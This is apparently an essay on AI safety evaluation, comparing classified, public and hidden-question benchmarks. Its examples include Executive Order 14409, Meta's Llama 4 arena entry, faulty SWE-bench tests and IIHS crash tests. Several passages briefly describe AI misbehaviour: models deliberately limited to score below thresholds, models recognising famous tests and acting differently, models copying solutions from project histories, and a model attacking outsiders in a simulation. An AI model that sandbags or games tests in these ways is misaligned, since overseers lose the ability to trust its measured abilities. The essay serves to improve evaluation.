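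Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security favours executive discretion and secrecy, and draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The order's narrow focus on cyber abilities supports his concern.

### Errors that nobody can catch

Published tests often turn out to have faults. For example, OpenAI could criticise the ARC-AGI-3 harness, which discarded the model's reasoning, because it knew how the harness worked. If a classified benchmark also discarded a model's reasoning, a dangerous model might score below the threshold, and very few people would be able to notice.

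The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for having the NSA director both help to set the standard and decide which models meet it, without giving anyone outside the job of catching mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first, and that cleared government agencies still make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and staff with the right skills, and do not depend on money from AI companies.

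This would protect the benchmark's contents while adding a second opinion. However, the centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to find technical errors but might be reluctant to challenge a decision their sponsor had already made.

Secrecy can also favour the companies that know the rules. In September 2026, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had shown it to selected technology companies but largely excluded smaller and open-source developers. Companies that know how a review works can prepare evidence and plan their release dates, while others may discover only late in development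 that the government wants access to their models.

Consulting OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made sense because they build most of the models the framework is meant to cover and could spot unworkable rules. But that doesn't justify hiding the finished framework from their competitors. Smaller companies may need it even more, since they have fewer lawyers and less contact with officials.

### What testers could publish safely

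The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where US government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. The comparison supports publishing AI scores more than test methods, because details of how a model breaks into a network might help someone copy the attack, a risk that crash-test data rarely poses.

A tester can publish results without publishing instructions for an attack. UK AISI did this in its reports on "The Last Ones", which cover how far each model got and how often it succeeded. For a jailbreak, a tester could publish the success rate at once and release technical details after the developer has fixed the weakness.

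Deciding whether to publish thresholds is harder. If the NSA published the score that makes a model "covered", a developer might try to make its model score just below it. Doing this precisely would be hard without seeing the questions, but the developer could limit the model's abilities during the test or submit a weaker version. The agency could reduce this risk by testing the final version and checking for deliberate underperformance. Foreign governments might also learn something from the score about what the United States considers dangerous, which could justify keeping the exact figure secret.

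A general description of the threshold for covered models would still be useful, and the NSA could publish one without revealing its tests. OpenAI has published what "Critical" means for cybersecurity without publishing the attacks it uses to test for it. Once a designated model is on sale, the NSA could also publish its name, how long the review took, and whether an outside assessor agreed.

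## Whether highly visible tests are adequate

Even an accurate benchmark score can be a poor reason to release a model. Most people learn about a new model from a few well-known scores, such as its leaderboard rank, which developers put in their launch announcements. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, calls these scores an important lever for marketing and adds that benchmark results circulate far beyond the conditions that produced them.

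### From a good result to a safe release

The argument from a good test result to a safe release has six premises:

1. The test measures the property that matters for safety.
2. The system that the testers examined is the one that the developer releases.
3. The test conditions resemble real use.
4. There were enough trials to support the claim.
5. The developer or tester would have reported a bad result.
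6. A bad result would have stopped the release.

If each of the six premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53%. Making one premise very strong does not help if another is false. For example, running a million trials instead of ten does not help if testers use the wrong version of the system.

The sixth premise matters less to someone who has seen a trustworthy test result, because that result is evidence about the model regardless of what the company would have done after a worse result. But many customers know only that a company tested its model and then released it, so they depend completely on this premise.

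Self-driving cars show how an accurate figure can fail to support a claim about safety. Companies that tested these cars on California's public roads reported their mileage and their "disengagements", the occasions when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. Even if every company counted correctly, ranking them by disengagement rate would not show whose cars were safest. Lin and colleagues point out that companies chose different routes and conditions, so a low rate could reflect easy roads. Disengagements also don't measure danger directly, since a cautious driver might take over when nothing is wrong.

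### How publicity affects the premises

Goodhart's law is the usual explanation for why famous measures become less reliable. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts Goodhart's observation that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control. Strathern later generalised this to the rule that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. A benchmark score is useful only while it rises and falls with the ability it is supposed to measure. Developers weaken that connection when they train on leaked questions, report results selectively, or tune a model to its raters' tastes.

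*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies Goodhart's law to companies that must comply with a metric and optimise for it instead of the outcome it is meant to measure. An acceptance threshold published in advance has the same disadvantage, although it makes the release decision easier to check.

Publicity can also make the premises stronger.

| Premise | How publicity can strengthen it | How publicity can weaken it |
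|---|---|---|
| Right property | Outsiders examine the test and find faults | Developers learn to raise the score without improving the property |
| Same system | Users can repeat the test on the released model | A company gains more by entering a specially tuned version |
| Realistic conditions | Critics expose a poor set-up, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3 | A model may recognise a famous test and behave differently |
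| Enough trials | Other groups add their own runs | A company has more reason to try many times and publish the best result |
| Bad results reported | Readers notice when a standard score is missing | A bad score does more damage, so a company has more reason to hide it |
| Bad result stops release | Customers and governments may object | A high score for a dangerous ability can also attract buyers |

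Publicity probably helps most with getting test results reported, especially when an outside group runs the test and the developer cannot suppress the result. Its most harmful effect is probably that the test may stop measuring the right property, because developers have more time to adapt to a famous test. Publicity does little to help detect rare failures, since no leaderboard runs the millions of trials needed to reveal them.

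The danger of an inflated score depends on what the test measures. If a model has memorised the answers to a coding test, a safety reviewer may overestimate its capability and be too cautious. If the test measures safety, an inflated score could lead to the release of a model that refuses the harmful requests in a well-known test but still complies with others.

### Llama 4 on the chatbot arena

LMArena runs a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It ranks the models by scores calculated from these votes. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced a score of 1417, which ranked second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model Meta had released. Willison admits in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that he missed this detail at first.

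LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see what had happened, and it changed its rules. Willison (2025) quotes its statement that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the arena version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, which suggests that Meta had tuned it to win votes.

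The version of Maverick that Meta released ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on LMArena, according to Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Most of the models above it had been available for some time. A social media post quoted in the article put it in 32nd place. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he also said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

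The arena's fame gave Meta a reason to enter a special version, but it also meant people noticed quickly. The released version had its own ranking by 11 April. LMArena could easily test exactly what users had because Meta had made the released model available for download. Outsiders may find it much harder to tell which version they are testing when a model runs only on the company's servers.

A high arena score would have been weak evidence of safety even if the right model had been tested. Voters choose answers they like, and OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering showed that people can like answers that are bad for them.

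A company can also gain an advantage even when it enters the same model it releases. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the arena had allowed a small group of companies to test several versions privately and submit only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

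Experiments on LMArena showed that testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score could help a developer even when the versions were identical. Scores vary by chance, so the best of ten is usually higher than a typical one. LMArena could prevent this by publishing the score of every version it tests.

### Faults in two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether a model could do software engineering. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a real bug and the code from before the fix. It must then write its own fix that passes tests it cannot see.

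OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained many bad problems. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers then routinely reported their models' scores at launch, and OpenAI also tracked coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct repairs for not using a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

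Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem, trying different approaches over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given little more than the problem's ID.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. These problems make up 6.2% of the test. The best published score had risen by only 6 percentage points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memorization could therefore account for all of that progress, although OpenAI does not report how many of these problems earlier models had solved.

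Tests that reject correct repairs lower a model's score, and memorised answers raise it. A developer therefore cannot treat a score of 80.9% as either a minimum or a maximum for the model's real ability. OpenAI's audit covered only problems that a model had often failed, so it would have missed many tests that accept incomplete repairs.

OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents examined these, a researcher judged 200 to be broken. A separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test was broken.

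A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score about 70%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks were easy to pass because their tests checked too little of the work. Models may also have copied answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

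Outsiders also found problems. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the test. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reproduces a comment from someone who checked all of SWE-bench Pro and estimated that 15 to 24% of its tasks are unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass. The commenter had reported the problem to the test's maintainers and received no reply.

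People could find these faults because the tasks were public. But 18 months passed between the release of SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's decision to abandon it, and in that time companies reported scores from it when they launched many models. Public scrutiny is a good way to improve a test, but it is too slow for a developer deciding whether to release a model next week.

### Crash tests and the passenger's side

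Car makers also design for well-known tests. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, introduced its small overlap front test in 2012. In the test, a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with only the outer quarter of its front, as if clipping a tree or another vehicle. At first, IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side.

By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these then earned a "good" rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). That year, IIHS ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one performed well enough for a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and one poor.

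The Toyota RAV4 did worst. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger's side than into the driver's side, and the door came open. In the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar holding the door hinges tore off. Only these two of the seven looked different on the left and right sides. But the Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical and still protected the passenger's side less well, so inspectors could not have found the weakness just by looking.

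IIHS also repeated an older test, which strikes 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4. Both did well. IIHS explained that many cars are sold worldwide, and countries with right-hand-drive cars run the older test on that side. At the time, nobody else ran the small overlap test. The samples were small, but the contrast suggests that manufacturers protected the sides that testers checked.

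IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to improve the driver's side first if that helped them change more vehicles quickly, because every car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. Manufacturers that did so were not cheating. The good ratings were accurate for drivers, but it would have been a mistake to assume that they applied to passengers. More than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

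The test also made cars safer. When it began, about 10% of vehicles were rated good and 40% were rated poor. By 2023, nearly every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides (IIHS, *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, 2023). IIHS had started testing the passenger's side in 2017 (Safe Home Alabama, *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*), and it merged the two ratings in 2024.

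In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die in a real frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The researchers could not separate small overlap crashes from other frontal crashes in the records, so the benefit in small overlap crashes was probably larger.

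Tuning to a test is therefore harmless, or even useful, when the improvement carries over to real use. A stronger frame protects the driver in similar crashes on the road, but memorising a repair is little help with any other fault. An AI model's improvement may carry over only partly. Astra's training against cheating seemed to help in OpenAI's test with a forbidden target but did not stop it attacking outsiders in UK AISI's simulation. So developers need to test their models outside the situations they trained for, as IIHS did when it tested the other side of the car.

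The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety was eventually able to check its crash-test ratings against deaths, but few AI safety tests have had an equally strong check. The institute's check also took more than ten years, far longer than most AI models stay on sale.

### The Mythos results and American policy

The strongest case for visible tests is that their results can prompt people to act. A confidential evaluation may be more rigorous, but it cannot put public pressure on a company, and customers cannot use it to compare one model with another. A striking public result can also change government policy.

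President Trump revoked President Biden's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it could find and potentially exploit software flaws. On 7 April, Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the risk from Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Anthropic first previewed the model around the time of the meeting, so officials were probably relying mainly on the company's own account. UK AISI's test on a simulated company network, also published in April, independently supported that account.

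The administration then began to intervene. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. On 5 May, the Commerce Department extended its voluntary testing programme to three more developers. The next day, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order on evaluating models before release, according to MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*.

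*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) recounts that Trump called off the signing of an order on 21 May. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

The sequence does not prove that Mythos caused the order, but several observers linked the two. Platformer attributes the administration's change of position to Mythos, and the Brennan Center says the model's release partly motivated the order. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, written by Council on Foreign Relations analysts for Just Security, describes an administration trying to keep its deregulatory approach while dealing with the cyber risks of tools like Mythos Preview. An obscure test probably would not have had the same effect in two months.

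Trump's executive order on AI and cybersecurity was weaker than the initial alarm had led people to expect. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that Mythos had seemed likely to bring a dramatic shift. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, quoted in Just Security, criticizes the order for not making its framework binding, saying that it "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead".

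The publicity may also help explain why the order covered only cyber abilities. Testers can demonstrate an attack on a computer network fairly quickly and safely, but they cannot do the same for a model helping someone make a biological weapon. If governments respond mainly to dramatic results, they may neglect dangers that are harder to demonstrate.

Still, the Mythos results were good grounds for concern. Treating them as evidence of danger did not require all six premises, and officials did not need an exact failure rate to start preparing banks for cyberattacks.

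### Public methods with hidden questions

Testers can avoid some of the problems of both full publication and full secrecy by publishing the method and results but keeping the questions secret.

IIHS does something similar when it tests the strength of car roofs. Manufacturers know how the test works, but IIHS randomly picks the driver's or passenger's side, so they have to reinforce both. In Mays's *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, an IIHS spokesman described this as a possible model for the small overlap test.

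In July 2026, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation, which never gives developers its test data. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them all with the same data and scoring. A public leaderboard lists each model's name, the task, the score and its uncertainty.

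This makes it much harder for a developer to train on the answers, and it gives a neutral body control of the test. But the programme began with only three tests and results from one model, although NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds. The first tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, not the dangers that release decisions usually depend on. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns that a model may perform differently on new data and tasks, and that its results are not an endorsement.

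| Arrangement | Can developers train on the questions? | Can outsiders find faults? | Can outsiders compare models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public method, hidden questions | Only if the questions leak | In the method, but not easily in the questions | Yes |
| Everything classified | Only if the questions leak | No, unless they have clearance | No |

Hiding the questions does not solve every problem. A developer that expects a bad score can skip a voluntary test, and one that takes part could submit a different model from the one it releases, as Meta did. If testers send questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to record them. A developer could also submit many versions and pick the one that scored best by chance, as companies did on the arena. Testers can reduce these risks by checking the released version, limiting submissions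 and publishing every result.

Who holds the test questions also matters. OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately, such as its own GDPval, in which trained reviewers grade work tasks. Private questions are less likely to end up in training data by accident. But if a developer holds the questions, outsiders have to trust it not to train on them, so a neutral holder is better for a test that will support a release decision.

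Faulty questions are the most serious remaining weakness. The audits of the two coding tests depended on engineers reading the tasks, and a hidden test could contain just as many mistakes. Testers could let a few independent experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and publish questions after replacing them.

Evaluators could test each model on a public set and a hidden set of equal difficulty. If a model scored 95% on the public set and 70% on the hidden one, the gap would roughly measure how far its developer had tuned it to the public test, and the hidden-set score would be the better guide for a release decision.
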